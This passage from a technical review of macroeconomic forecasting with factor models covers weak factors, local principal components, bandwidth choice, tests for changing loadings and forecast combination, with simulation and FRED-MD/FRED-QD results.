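Components: N^(−α/2) and N^(−(3α−1)/2)

Ridge and random projections: N^(−α/2) and N^(−(3α−1)/4)

All three methods are therefore certain to work in large samples only if α is above 1/3. When α is 0.5, the guaranteed rate is N^(−1/4) for components and N^(−1/8) for the other two. At these rates, halving the distance would take 16 times as many predictors and periods for components and 256 times as many for ridge. Ridge is slower because a penalty light enough to preserve a weak factor lets in more noise.

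With strong loadings, all three methods have the same rate, so earlier work found a slower rate for ridge only because its proofs were limited. The rates are also equal with weak loadings if the noise is independent over time and N and T grow together. Components regain their advantage if N grows faster than T.

In simulations with noise that was independent over time, components gave the most accurate forecasts at every sample size and loading strength tested. When the loadings were weak, their advantage over ridge kept growing as N increased with T fixed, but not as T increased with N fixed. In small samples with both weak loadings and correlated noise, components lost accuracy while ridge hardly changed, so ridge forecast better.

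Boot and Keijsers then forecast 127 FRED-MD series from 1980 to 2023, choosing the settings of each method by past forecast errors. When the estimation window had slightly more months than there were predictors (T = 7N/6), components beat ridge for only about 10% of the series. When it had a third as many months as predictors, the share rose to nearly 40%. A second test used ten-year windows of either monthly or quarterly data for 102 series:

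| Data | Observations per window | Components beat ridge | Components beat random projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 120 | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| Quarterly | 40 | 19.6% | 18.6% |

Components thus did relatively better when T was small compared with N, as the theory predicts, but ridge still forecast most series more accurately, probably because the noise in macroeconomic data is correlated.

These percentages include wins of any size, and some of the changes may be due to chance. For one measure of industrial production, the test statistic for ridge against components went from 1.30 with the longest window to −1.40 with the shortest, and neither value is significant. A shorter sample also makes a weak factor harder to find, as the example with five useful predictors shows, so components don't become more accurate in absolute terms when data are scarce.

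### Predictors arranged in rows and columns

Weak factors can be an even bigger problem when predictors have two dimensions, such as the same economic indicators for many countries. If a factor affects a fifth of the countries and a fifth of the indicators, it appears in only 4% of the series. Hou, Gao and Tsay (2026), in *Supervised Factor-Augmented Matrix Regression with Weak Factors*, use the target to find that 4%:

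1. Compute the absolute correlation between the target and each series.
2. Average these correlations for each country, and keep the countries above a threshold.
3. Average the correlations for each indicator across only those countries, and keep the indicators above a second threshold.
4. Extract factors from the remaining series and regress the target on them.

Dropping the unaffected countries first makes the useful indicators easier to recognise, because their averages then contain less noise. The forecaster can instead start with the indicators if the factor is easier to detect there.

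In one simulation with 50 rows, 250 columns and 100 periods, the factors affected ten rows and 27 columns. The average error in the estimated factors was 0.072 with selection, compared with 0.162 for a method that uses the two dimensions without selection. When the factors affected 33 rows and 143 columns, selection made no difference. These figures measure how well the method recovers the factors, so the gain in forecast accuracy could be smaller.

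The method needs a fairly long sample to find exactly the right rows and columns. In simulations with 100 rows and 100 columns, a fifth of each useful, it found them 1% of the time with 100 periods and 31% of the time with 200. Extreme values are a bigger problem. When Hou and colleagues replaced 1% of the noise values with draws from a distribution prone to huge outliers, selection by ordinary correlations almost never found the right set, even in large samples. Selection by rank correlations still worked well in the larger samples, so it is safer for data that include months like April 2020.

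## 2017: computing principal components locally in time

The methods so far assume that each predictor's loadings stay roughly constant over the estimation sample. Stock and Watson's 2002 proof allows for small, unrelated drifts but not for a shift in many loadings at once. Local principal components deal with such shifts by estimating the loadings separately for each date, mostly from observations near that date.

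### When half the predictors change sign

In the example with one factor behind 100 predictors, suppose 50 of the loadings switch from 1 to −1 halfway through the sample, while the other 50 stay at 1. A predictor from the first group and one from the second have a covariance of 1 before the change and −1 after it, so their full-sample covariance is zero. Two predictors from the same group have a covariance of 1 throughout.

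The full-sample correlation matrix therefore splits into two uncorrelated blocks of 50 predictors, each with a leading eigenvalue of 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. Ordinary principal components suggest two equally important factors, although there is only one. Within either half of the sample, the leading eigenvalue is 50.5 and the other 99 are 0.5.

How much accuracy a forecast loses depends on how many components the forecaster keeps. Suppose the target always equals the factor plus noise of variance 1, and there are 200 observations. If the forecaster keeps both components, the regression can reconstruct the average of the 50 stable predictors, which follows the factor in both halves. This requires an extra coefficient and leaves the other 50 predictors unused, but the expected squared error rises only from 1.015 to about 1.03.

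Keeping one component is much riskier. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, chance determines how the components combine the two groups. Usually one component is close to the sum of the two group averages, which follows the factor before the change and is nearly zero afterwards. The other is close to their difference, which is nearly zero before the change and follows the factor afterwards. The leading component is the one that follows the factor in the half where the factor happened to vary more. If that was the earlier half, the component contains almost no information about the factor today, and the expected squared error is about 2, the same as with no predictors.

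Each such change can add as many components as there are factors, so five factors and one change could produce ten components. In *Unstable Diffusion Indexes*, Massacci (2019) notes that these extra components add estimation error but no information. Ordinary components keep their usual accuracy in large samples if the number of series that change is at most of order √N. When more series change at a single date, Massacci estimates that date and computes separate components before and after it.

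Some changes leave the number of components the same. *Singularity-Based Consistent QML Estimation of Multiple Breakpoints in High-Dimensional Factor Models* (2025) calls these rotational and calls changes that add components singular. If all 100 loadings had switched sign together, the full sample would still have one component, equal to the factor before the change and to minus the factor afterwards. The target's coefficient on it would appear to switch sign, so the forecaster would need a forecasting regression whose coefficients can change, because local loadings alone would not help.

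### Su and Wang's algorithm

Motta, Hafner and von Sachs (2011), in *Locally Stationary Factor Models*, treated loadings as smooth functions of time and estimated them from the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix that changes over time. Su and Wang (2017), in *On Time-Varying Factor Models*, developed a local version of principal components that estimates the factors and the changing loadings together. Their model is

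xᵢₜ = λᵢ(t/T)′Fₜ + eᵢₜ,

where λᵢ is now a function of the date's position in the sample.

The bandwidth b is the share of the sample that the method uses on each side of a date. Liu, Cai and Su (2025), in *Time-varying Factor-augmented Forecasting Models with Variable Selection*, set out the algorithm, which has four steps for each date s:

1. Give every date t the weight K(u)/b, where u = (t − s)/(Tb). A common choice for K is the Epanechnikov kernel, 0.75(1 − u²) for u between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere.
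2. Multiply the predictors at each date by the square root of that date's weight.
3. Compute the leading eigenvectors of the weighted data, one for each factor, and regress the weighted predictors on them. The coefficients are the loadings at date s.
4. Regress the original, unweighted predictors at date s on these loadings, across the N series. The coefficients are the factors at date s.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to computing principal components from a covariance matrix that gives nearby dates the most weight. *Time-Varying Matrix Factor Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents the calculation this way for data arranged in rows and columns, such as trade between pairs of countries.

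Step 4 is needed because loadings and factors change at different speeds. If the loadings move slowly, they can be estimated using neighbouring dates. The factor can jump from one quarter to the next, so its value has to be estimated from that quarter's predictors. In the example, at dates well after the change, step 3 gives loadings close to 1 for one group and −1 for the other. Step 4 then recovers the factor by subtracting one group from the other.

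Repeating the steps for every date gives a complete factor series. The forecaster regresses the target on this series and puts the latest factor values into the fitted equation. A fair test has to repeat the whole calculation at each forecast date, because the loadings for past dates also depend on later observations.

### Choosing the bandwidth

A wider bandwidth reduces the error in estimating the loadings by using more observations, but it follows changes in the loadings more slowly because some of those observations come from when the loadings were different.

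The table shows this trade-off at the last of 262 quarters, the date that matters most for a forecast. It gives the expected squared error in one estimated loading, assuming that the factor is known, the observations are independent, and the factor and the predictor's noise both have variance 1. The local estimates use Epanechnikov weights.

| Quarters used | Constant loading | Loading falls steadily from 1 to 0 | Loading falls steadily from 1 to −1 |
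|---|---|---|---|
| Last 17 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Last 34 | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.045 |
| Last 68 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.056 |
| Last 131 | 0.009 | 0.044 | 0.150 |
| All 262, equally weighted | 0.004 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

If the loading is constant, the full sample is best and a window of 34 quarters makes the error about nine times as large. If the loading falls from 1 to 0, the best of these windows is 68 quarters, or 34 quarters if it falls twice as fast.

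Liu and colleagues set the bandwidth by a rule of thumb:

b = (2.35/√12) × T^(−1/5) × N^(−1/10).

Su and Wang (2020), in *Testing for Structural Changes in Factor Models via a Nonparametric Regression*, explain where the constant comes from. For the Epanechnikov kernel, the standard rule multiplies the smoothing variable's standard deviation by 2.35. Here the smoothing variable is the date's position in the sample, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and so has a standard deviation of 1/√12.

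For the 207 series and 262 quarters that Liu and colleagues took from FRED-QD, the rule gives a bandwidth of about 0.13, or 34 quarters (eight and a half years) on each side of a date. For 126 monthly series and 807 months, it gives about 88 months, or just over seven years, so monthly data shorten the window only slightly. Without the term in N, which Su and Wang's 2020 test omits, the quarterly window would be 58 quarters on each side.

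The rule depends only on the size of the data set, so it gives the same bandwidth whether the loadings are constant or change quickly, although the table shows that these cases need very different windows. Su and Wang's 2020 paper also describes choosing the bandwidth by cross-validation, which leaves out one date at a time, estimates its loadings from the other dates and checks how well they fit that date's predictors. This adapts the bandwidth to the data, but the bandwidth that best fits the predictors may not be the one that best forecasts the target.

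### The end of the sample

In the middle of the sample, a bandwidth of 34 quarters covers 68 quarters, which are equivalent to about 57 equally weighted ones because distant quarters get little weight. At the forecast date there are no later observations, so only the last 34 quarters remain, equivalent to about 28. The loadings used for the forecast are therefore the least precise.

The weights also need a correction near the ends of the sample. At the last date, half of the kernel falls beyond the data, so the weights add up to only half their normal total. Without a correction, the estimated loadings would be too small by a factor of √2 and the estimated factor too large by the same amount. The forecaster would then put a factor value 41% too large into an equation estimated mostly from correctly scaled values. The correction divides each date's weights by the share of the kernel that lies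 inside the sample, which is one half at the last date and 1 in the middle.

This fixes the scale, but the loadings for the last date are still estimated from old data. With Epanechnikov weights, the average observation is about 13 quarters old, so if the loadings are trending, the estimates are roughly the loadings of three years ago. In the middle of the sample, a steady trend causes little error because earlier and later observations offset each other, but curvature in the loadings still causes an error of order b². Su and Wang (2017) ignored such bias terms, and *Corrigendum to "On time-varying factor models"* (Su and Wang, 2020) corrected the 2017 paper's results on estimation.

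At the forecast date, the local method is close to a rolling window. If the kernel gave equal weight to every date within the bandwidth, the two would use the same observations in the same way. They differ more at earlier dates. A forecaster with a rolling window of 34 quarters normally estimates the forecasting regression on only those quarters too. The local method gives a factor series for the whole sample, so the forecasting regression can use all 262 quarters if the target's relationship with the factor is stable. If that relationship also changes, the regression needs its own local weights and a second bandwidth.

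The gradual weights also help the method adapt somewhat faster. In the sign-change example, the leading component at the forecast date follows the old pattern until the observations since the change have more than half of the weight. This takes about 12 quarters with a 34-quarter bandwidth and Epanechnikov weights, 17 with an equally weighted window of the same length, and as many quarters as there were before the change with an expanding window. Even the local method could therefore miss the factor completely for three years after a sudden change if the forecaster kept only one component.

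### The number of local components

Criteria that assume constant loadings can count too many factors when the loadings change, so Su and Wang proposed a local one. It chooses the k that minimises

IC(k) = ln V(k) + k × [(N + Tb)/(N × Tb)] × ln m,

where V(k) is the average squared residual when each date has its own loadings, and m is the smaller of N and Tb. This is Bai and Ng's ICp2 with the sample length T replaced by Tb, the number of periods on one side of a date.

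With 207 series and a bandwidth of 34 quarters, the local penalty is about 0.12 per factor, compared with 0.046 for ICp2 on the full sample. To be included, another local component must therefore reduce the residual variance by about 11%, instead of 4.5%. The local penalty is higher because each set of loadings is estimated from fewer observations and can fit more noise. Massacci's criterion for a single break doubles the ICp2 penalty to 0.092, because each factor then has two sets of loadings.

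Su and Wang (2020) recommend the local criterion because it remains valid when the loadings change, while the usual criteria typically fail. The practical difference may be small when the changes are moderate. In their simulations with changing loadings, one of Bai and Ng's criteria overestimated the number of factors only slightly, and by less in larger samples.

Liu and colleagues allow up to eight factors in their US data and select five with the local criterion. Chen and colleagues instead adapt Ahn and Horenstein's eigenvalue ratio, averaging each ratio over all dates before picking the largest. Both approaches give one number of factors for the whole sample, so a factor that matters only in some years must be either kept throughout or dropped entirely. *Inference for time-varying factor models under local stationarity* (Wu, Zhou and Hong, 2026) lets the number of factors change over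 time as well, and replaces the kernel with a sieve, which builds each loading's path from a set of simple curves.

### Why local components can jump

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. This is harmless in an ordinary calculation because the regression coefficient changes sign with it. A local calculation finds new eigenvectors at every date, so their signs can differ from one date to the next. *Mortality Forecasting using Factor Models* (2021) points out that the usual restrictions determine factors and time-varying loadings only up to sign, so they do not prevent this.

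Suppose the target equals one factor plus noise of variance 1, and the local component has the wrong sign at a random 10% of dates. The regression coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8, and the expected squared error rises from 1 to 1.36. Most of the increase occurs when the latest value has the wrong sign, because the forecast then moves in the wrong direction.

With several factors, the components can also swap places or mix the factors differently over time. Suppose factor A moves 60 predictors and factor B moves the other 40, and 20 predictors gradually switch from A to B. The leading component follows A at early dates and B at late ones. A regression on both components with constant coefficients cannot undo the swap, and one with smoothly changing coefficients also handles it poorly, because the correct coefficients jump at the date of the swap.

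Statisticians describe the mix at each date by a rotation matrix. Cheung (2024), in *Avoiding jumps in the rotation matrix of time-varying factor models*, proposed a simple way to prevent jumps in this matrix, which substantially reduced the mean squared forecast error in simulations. Cheung (2024), in *Identification of Time-Varying Factor Models*, also worked out restrictions under which the factors and loadings can be estimated without any unknown rotation. Liu and colleagues use one set of these restrictions, which ties the factors to a few named series:

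- The factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
- The first named series responds only to the first factor, and positively.
- The second responds positively to the second factor, may respond to the first, and does not respond to any others. The pattern continues until there are as many named series as factors.

A small example shows how this removes a jump. Suppose that at one date the estimated loadings on two components are (0.6, 0.8) for employment and (1.0, 0.5) for industrial production. The first factor is defined as 0.6 times the first component plus 0.8 times the second, and the second factor as 0.8 times the first component minus 0.6 times the second. The loadings on these factors are (1, 0) for employment and again (1.0, 0.5) for industrial production.

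If the first component changes sign at the next date, the estimated loadings become (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1.0, 0.5). The same rule then changes the sign of the first component's weight in both factors, so the factors stay the same. For more than two factors, a standard matrix calculation called the QR decomposition finds the required combinations at each date.

For their five factors, Liu and colleagues chose payroll employment, industrial production, the five-year Treasury rate, the consumption price index and bank reserves, in that order. If the loading of a chosen series changes sign, the rule will flip the factor's sign at that point and create the kind of jump it should prevent. A series with a strong and stable link to its factor is a safer choice.

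The restrictions also add estimation error, because the rotation depends on the estimated loadings of just a few series. Liu and colleagues prove that when N is much larger than Tb, this error dominates, and the error in the factors shrinks at the rate 1/√(Tb) instead of 1/√N. With 207 series and 34 quarters, those rates are about 0.17 and 0.07. Adding more predictors would then do little to make the factors more precise.

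### Testing whether the loadings change

Local components are worth their extra estimation error only if the loadings change enough. Su and Wang's 2017 paper includes a test of whether the loadings change at all. The test compares local and ordinary estimates of the common components, which are the parts of the predictors that the factors explain. Comparing the loadings directly would be misleading because the rotation can differ by date. In a common component, each loading is multiplied by its factor and the products are summed, so any rotation cancels out.

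The test computes the common components once with constant loadings and once with local ones, and averages the squared differences over all series and dates. A large average is evidence against constant loadings. The test gave strong evidence that the loadings had changed in the US macroeconomic data from a 2009 study by Stock and Watson.

Su and Wang's 2020 test starts from ordinary components and checks whether the predictors' loadings on them vary over time. In simulations, the paper compared both tests with three earlier ones designed to find a single break. The table gives the percentage of samples of 100 series and 100 periods in which each test rejected constant loadings at the 5% level.

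| Loadings | 2017 test | 2020 test | Three earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.6 | 5.0 | 0.6 to 3.4 |
| One break halfway | 67.4 | 72.2 | 0.8 to 5.9 |
| Several breaks | 26.0 | 29.4 | 0.6 to 3.9 |
| Gradual change in one direction | 41.2 | 37.2 | 4.9 to 35.8 |

The earlier tests hardly ever detected breaks in these samples. The two local tests did much better but still missed most cases of several breaks or gradual change. With 200 periods, the 2017 test detected between 77% and 98% of the changes. The local tests can also find changes near the end of the sample, which matter most to a forecaster, whereas the earlier tests search only the middle. The local tests lose power as the break moves towards the end, because fewer observations follow it. *A Robust Residual-Based Test for Structural Changes in Factor Models* (2024) proposes a test intended to detect smaller changes than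 almost all existing tests can.

No test can detect a rotation common to all the predictors, such as all loadings changing sign together, because the data look the same as if the factor had changed sign. A rejection also doesn't mean local components will forecast better, because with enough data a test can detect changes too small to justify estimating the loadings from 34 quarters instead of 262.

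It also matters how the loadings change. Su and Wang assume that the loadings follow smooth paths, apart from occasional breaks, while in other models they change randomly, with each period's change unrelated to the last. *Distinguishing Time-Varying Factor Models* (Fu, Su and Wang, 2025) provides tests to tell these two kinds of change apart.

### Local in the state of the economy

If relationships change with the business cycle, the most relevant observations may be far apart in time. In a recession, a window of the last 34 quarters might contain no earlier recession. If an eighth of all quarters were in recessions, a sample of 262 quarters would contain about 33 recession quarters, nearly as many as the 34 quarters in the local window at the forecast date.

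Pelger and Xiong (2018), in *State-Varying Factor Models of Large Dimensions*, therefore replace time with an observed state variable, such as unemployment or expected stock market volatility. They weight each date by how close its state is to the state of interest, and the eigenvectors of the weighted data give the loadings for that state. The loadings can then change quickly and often, as long as similar states recur. The time-based method is better suited to a permanent change, such as a new monetary policy regime.

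Pelger and Xiong applied the method to the yields of US Treasury bonds with different maturities. Analysts usually call the first component the level, because it moves all the yields in the same direction. In recessions and at times of high volatility or unemployment, this component explained less of the variation and depended more on long-term bonds. The next two components, the slope and curvature, shifted towards short-term bonds. A single set of loadings would average over these differences.

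They also modelled the returns of shares in the S&P 500, using the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, as the state. A model with constant loadings needed three more factors to explain the same amount of variation, both in and out of sample. A portfolio based on the state-varying factors earned five times the risk-adjusted return out of sample. These results concern how well the factors describe and price the shares, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasting a separate target.

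Pelger and Xiong show that the method tolerates moderate measurement error in the state variable, and that it can still beat constant loadings if the chosen variable is only related to the true cause of the changes in loadings. But their theory allows only one state variable at a time, and adding more would spread the observations thinly over many combinations of states. The state must also be known when the forecast is made. The VIX is available immediately, but official recession dates are announced months late.

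## 2020 to 2026: forecasting tests of local components

A principal component forecast relies on the loadings and on the forecasting coefficients, which link the factors to the target. Either can change, but *Forecasting in factor augmented regressions under structural change* points out that most studies assume both are constant. Local principal components relax this assumption only for the loadings, so how much they help depends on whether the loadings or the coefficients are changing.

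### Changing loadings and changing coefficients

In the example with one factor behind 100 predictors, suppose that halfway through a sample of 200 observations, half of the loadings rise from 0.5 to 1.5 and the other half fall from 1.5 to 0.5. By symmetry, the first component of the full sample is still proportional to the average of the predictors. That average responds equally to the factor in both halves of the sample and captures 99% of the factor's variance, so the change does almost no harm. The change also creates a second component, the difference between the two groups of predictors, which explains about 12% of the predictors' variance even though there is only one factor.

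Now suppose the loadings stay constant and the target's coefficient on the factor falls from 1.5 to 0.5 at the same date. A regression on all 200 observations gives a coefficient of about 1, which is 0.5 too high. This error adds 0.25 to an expected squared error of 1. Estimating the coefficient from only the last 100 observations adds about 0.01 instead.

The changes in the loadings are harmless here because they cancel out. In the earlier example, where half of the loadings switched sign, a forecast from one component could miss the factor completely. Stock and Watson (2009), in *Forecasting in Dynamic Factor Models Subject to Structural Instability*, examined which case is closer to US data. They used 144 quarterly series from 1959 to 2006 and computed components from 109 of them. They split the sample at 1984, around the start of the Great Moderation, and compared ways of handling the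 break.

The loadings changed considerably around 1984, but the components still gave stable estimates of the factors. The best forecasts used components estimated from the full sample, with coefficients estimated from only part of it or allowed to vary over time. This favours modelling changes in the coefficients first. The test allowed for one break, at a date that economists identified only years later, so a forecaster in the 1980s could not have split the sample the same way.

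Stock and Watson also show where a change in the coefficients can come from. If Φ describes how the factors depend on their own previous values, the forecast of series i made h quarters ahead is

λᵢ′ΦʰFₜ + the effect of the series' own recent noise.

A series' coefficients on the factors change if its loadings λᵢ change. They also change if the factor dynamics Φ change, even if every loading stays the same, and local components cannot correct for that. A change in how long the series' own noise lasts, perhaps because a statistical agency redesigned a survey, affects only the coefficients on that noise. Stable loadings with unstable coefficients on the factors therefore suggest that the factor dynamics have changed.

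Bates, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Consistent factor estimation in dynamic factor models with structural instability*. In their simulations based on real data, unstable loadings had a limited effect on the estimated factors and the forecasts, but a larger effect on the estimated number of factors.

### Letting both change

*A time-varying diffusion index forecasting model* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) combines local components with forecasting coefficients that change over time. Wei Liu's conference poster *Time-varying Factor-augmented Regression Model for High-dimensional Data* adds a proof that such forecasts approach the best possible forecast in large samples.

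The poster also reports one of the few direct comparisons with ordinary components, using 33 quarterly predictors to forecast eight US series, including industrial production, employment and consumer prices, from 1987 to 2019. The fully local method was more accurate than the standard regression on components and than versions with rolling windows of 40 or 80 quarters. This is encouraging, but 33 predictors are few for estimating factors. The poster also gives 1990 as the start of the data, three years after the first forecast, so at least one of the dates must be wrong. The standard regression holds both the loadings and the coefficients constant, so the comparison with it does not show whether the improvement came from letting the loadings vary, the coefficients vary, or both.

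Coefficients that change over time are hard to estimate precisely at the forecast date. The local constant method runs a weighted regression on recent observations. The local linear method also estimates each coefficient's trend and extends it to the latest date, which removes the bias from using old observations but makes the estimate much noisier. With Epanechnikov weights, the variance of a coefficient at the end of the sample is about 1.2/(Tb) for the local constant estimate and 4.5/(Tb) for the local linear one, where Tb is the number of quarters in the bandwidth and the factor and noise have variance 1.

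The table uses these large-sample formulas with 262 quarters and a bandwidth of 60. It shows the error added to the forecast as a share of the noise variance, assuming the factors are known and each regression has an intercept.

| Method | One factor, constant coefficient | Five factors, constant coefficients | One factor, coefficient falls steadily from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, all quarters | 0.8% | 2.3% | 26% |
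| Local constant | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| Local linear | 15% | 45% | 15% |

With one factor, local estimation makes forecasts only slightly worse if the coefficient is constant and much better if it drifts. With five factors, the local linear method adds almost half of the noise variance to the forecast error, which is a strong reason to leave out factors that do not help forecast the target.

### Dropping irrelevant components

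Liu and colleagues do this with a group LASSO. They compute local components, then regress the target on them with local linear coefficients. The group LASSO penalises the square root of the summed squares of each component's coefficients across all dates, so it keeps or drops the component for the whole sample. Ordinary LASSO penalises each coefficient separately, so it could drop a component in 1990 and bring it back in 1991.

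The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate all the coefficient paths without a penalty.
2. Give each path a penalty weight based on its size in step 1. Small paths get the full penalty, and the weight falls to zero for large ones, so that the method does not shrink important coefficients.
3. Add a similar penalty on the trends, which removes them for coefficients that hardly change.
4. Minimise the squared errors plus both penalties, choosing the overall strength of the penalty by an information criterion.

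In the criterion, one changing coefficient counts as 36/(35b) constant ones, where b is the bandwidth as a share of the sample. When b is 0.2, that is about five. Liu and colleagues prove that in large samples the method drops all the irrelevant components and estimates the other coefficients as precisely as if the forecaster had known which components mattered.

They compared it with an earlier model by Fu, Su and Wang that also uses local components and changing coefficients but keeps every component. In simulations with four factors, the new method selected exactly the right ones in at least 92% of samples. The table gives the new method's median mean squared error divided by the earlier model's, with 200 predictors and 200 periods. In the last column, the size of the target's noise varies with the factors.

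| Factors that matter | Steady noise | Changing noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

The 17% reduction in error at the bottom right is surprising because all four factors matter there, so the method gains nothing by dropping any. A likely reason is that Liu and colleagues replaced the earlier model's local constant coefficients with local linear ones for these simulations. Local linear coefficients are much noisier at the forecast date, and the new method can avoid much of that noise by removing unnecessary trends. The earlier model might have come closer to the new method's accuracy in its original form.

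The test on US data used 207 quarterly series from FRED-QD to forecast eight targets up to four quarters ahead. The table again gives the new method's mean squared error divided by that of the earlier model.

| Target | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Disposable income | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Help-wanted index | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
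| Unemployment rate | 0.91 | 1.15 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Consumption | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Inventories relative to sales | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Producer prices | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Consumer prices without shelter | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The new method was more accurate in 29 of the 32 cases, including all 16 at the three- and four-quarter horizons. Liu and colleagues suggest that more factors become irrelevant at longer horizons, which makes the penalty more useful.

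This evidence is weaker than the count suggests. All 32 cases cover the same ten quarters, from the end of 2022 to the start of 2025, so a few unusual quarters could decide many of the comparisons. The period includes no recession, and the paper reports no significance tests for the comparisons. The series were also standardised, and the number of factors chosen, using data up to 2025. Both methods had this advantage, so it probably distorts the ratios of their errors less than the errors themselves.

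The comparison also leaves out ordinary components, LASSO on the original predictors, simple averages and a no-change forecast. The size of the errors suggests that a no-change forecast might have done well. For the unemployment rate one quarter ahead, the mean squared error was 2.47 for the new method and 2.73 for the earlier one. If these figures are in percentage points, the typical error was about 1.6 points, at a time when unemployment stayed between roughly 3.5% and 4.2%. The errors would also be large in standardised units, since always forecasting the mean gives a mean squared error of about 1 over the full sample. Unless the paper used some other scale, the penalty reduced the error but the forecast was still poor.

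### A three-pass filter with changing slopes

*Time Varying Three Pass Regression Filter* (Dendramis, Kapetanios and Marcellino, 2023) provides a longer test of a related method. It adapts Kelly and Pruitt's filter by giving nearby dates more weight in the first pass, which estimates the loadings, and in the third, which produces the forecast. The two passes have separate bandwidths, so the loadings and the forecasting coefficients can change at different speeds. The forecaster chooses the bandwidths using recent forecast errors or a version of BIC.

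The theory lets the loadings move randomly instead of along smooth paths. In simulations where the loadings followed one such random process, the version tuned by forecast errors had a mean squared error between 0.67 and 0.97 times that of the ordinary filter. When the loadings were constant, the ratio ranged from 0.98 to 1.44. The version tuned by BIC is the safer choice. Its gains were similar when the loadings changed, and its ratio stayed between 0.97 and 1.02 when they were constant, because its bandwidths could be wide enough to make it almost the same as the ordinary filter.

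Dendramis and colleagues then forecast 25 US series from a panel of 206, over 151 quarters starting in the mid-1980s. The table gives mean squared errors relative to the ordinary filter for some of the main targets.

| Target | One ordinary component, 1 quarter | 4 quarters | Changing slopes, tuned by errors, 1 quarter | 4 quarters | Changing slopes, tuned by BIC, 1 quarter | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
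| GDP | 1.19 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Manufacturing production | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 1.23 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Employment | 1.21 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Consumer prices without food and energy | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Federal funds rate | 1.07 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | 0.86 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

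Changing slopes helped mainly at short horizons. When tuned by forecast errors, the method beat the ordinary filter for 19 of the 25 targets one quarter ahead but for only eight four quarters ahead. Dendramis and colleagues attribute the difference to forecasting directly four quarters ahead, which weakens the link between the target and the predictors. In Liu, Cai and Su's test, the gains came mainly at longer horizons, but both methods there had changing coefficients, so those gains were due to the penalty.

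A count of the best method for each target and horizon is less favourable to changing slopes. A version with changing slopes was best in 23 of 50 cases, or 16 when the sample ended before the pandemic. Three of the eight methods had changing slopes, so one of them would have been best in about 19 cases if every method had an equal chance. The overall lead therefore depends on the pandemic quarters. Versions with changing slopes did somewhat better in recessions, where they were best in 27 cases, but there were few recession quarters.

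For GDP growth, a better fit to the past did not reliably lead to better forecasts. Over the full sample, the factor with changing slopes fit GDP growth with a mean squared error of 0.36, compared with 0.51 for the ordinary filter and 0.80 for the first principal component. In forecasts one quarter ahead, the method was 5% worse than the ordinary filter when tuned by errors and 2% better when tuned by BIC.

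### Averages with changing weights

A forecaster can also average the forecasts of several models, using weights that change over time. Chen, Hong and Li (2024) do this for regressions on factors in *Time-varying forecast combination for factor-augmented regressions with smooth structural changes*. They choose the weights by local cross-validation, which uses each regression's errors on observations left out of the estimation. Errors near the current date count most, so a regression's weight can rise when its factors become more useful.

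Chen and Maung (2020) study changing weights more generally in *Time-varying Forecast Combination for High-Dimensional Data*. They regress the target on existing forecasts and estimate the changing weights and intercept by local linear regression. To reduce the noise at the forecast date, they add a mirror image of the past observations as artificial future ones. This cuts the variance of the weights by more than 70%, which matches the fall from 4.5 to 1.2 in the formulas above. But the mirrored data have no trend at the forecast date, so the method loses the trend correction that makes local linear estimates attractive.

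The first test combined four forecasts of US inflation, one each from past inflation, economic activity, interest rates and a survey of professionals. The table gives mean squared errors over 12 quarters.

| Combination | All consumer prices | Without shelter | Without food and energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing weights and intercept | 0.182 | 0.451 | 0.050 |
| Constant weights and intercept | 0.186 | 0.929 | 0.048 |
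| Constant weights, no intercept | 0.477 | 0.518 | 0.110 |
| Simple average | 0.485 | 0.702 | 0.127 |

Weights that changed over time beat the simple average for all three indexes. For two of them, a regression with constant weights did about as well, as long as it had an intercept. The intercept corrects forecasts that are too high or too low on average, and seems to explain most of the gain. Changing the weights made a clear difference only for prices without shelter. With so few forecasts, none of the advantages over the simple average was significant at the 5% level in the Diebold–Mariano test.

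The second test combined 13 one-predictor forecasts of US share returns over 20 quarters. The ratio of mean squared error to that of the historical mean was 1.05 for changing weights, 0.95 for the simple average and 4.12 for a regression with constant weights and an intercept. When Chen and Maung added a penalty that drops unhelpful forecasts, the ratio for changing weights fell to 0.87, but the improvement over the simple average was not significant at the 10% level. The penalised version also benefited from using data standardised over the whole sample.

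### The comparison still missing

No published test appears to compare local components, ordinary components, LASSO on the predictors and simple averages on the same data. Wei Liu's poster compares local with ordinary components, and Liu, Cai and Su compare two local methods. Dendramis, Kapetanios and Marcellino include ordinary components and components of predictors chosen by a relative of LASSO, but not local components or a simple average.

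A useful test would also separate the two kinds of change by pairing both ordinary and local components with both constant and changing coefficients, giving four forecasts for each target. Stock and Watson's 2009 study came close to this design, but with a single break instead of gradual change. If their result also holds for gradual change, ordinary components with changing coefficients would be a strong, simpler rival to the fully local methods.

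### Why local methods are prone to leaks

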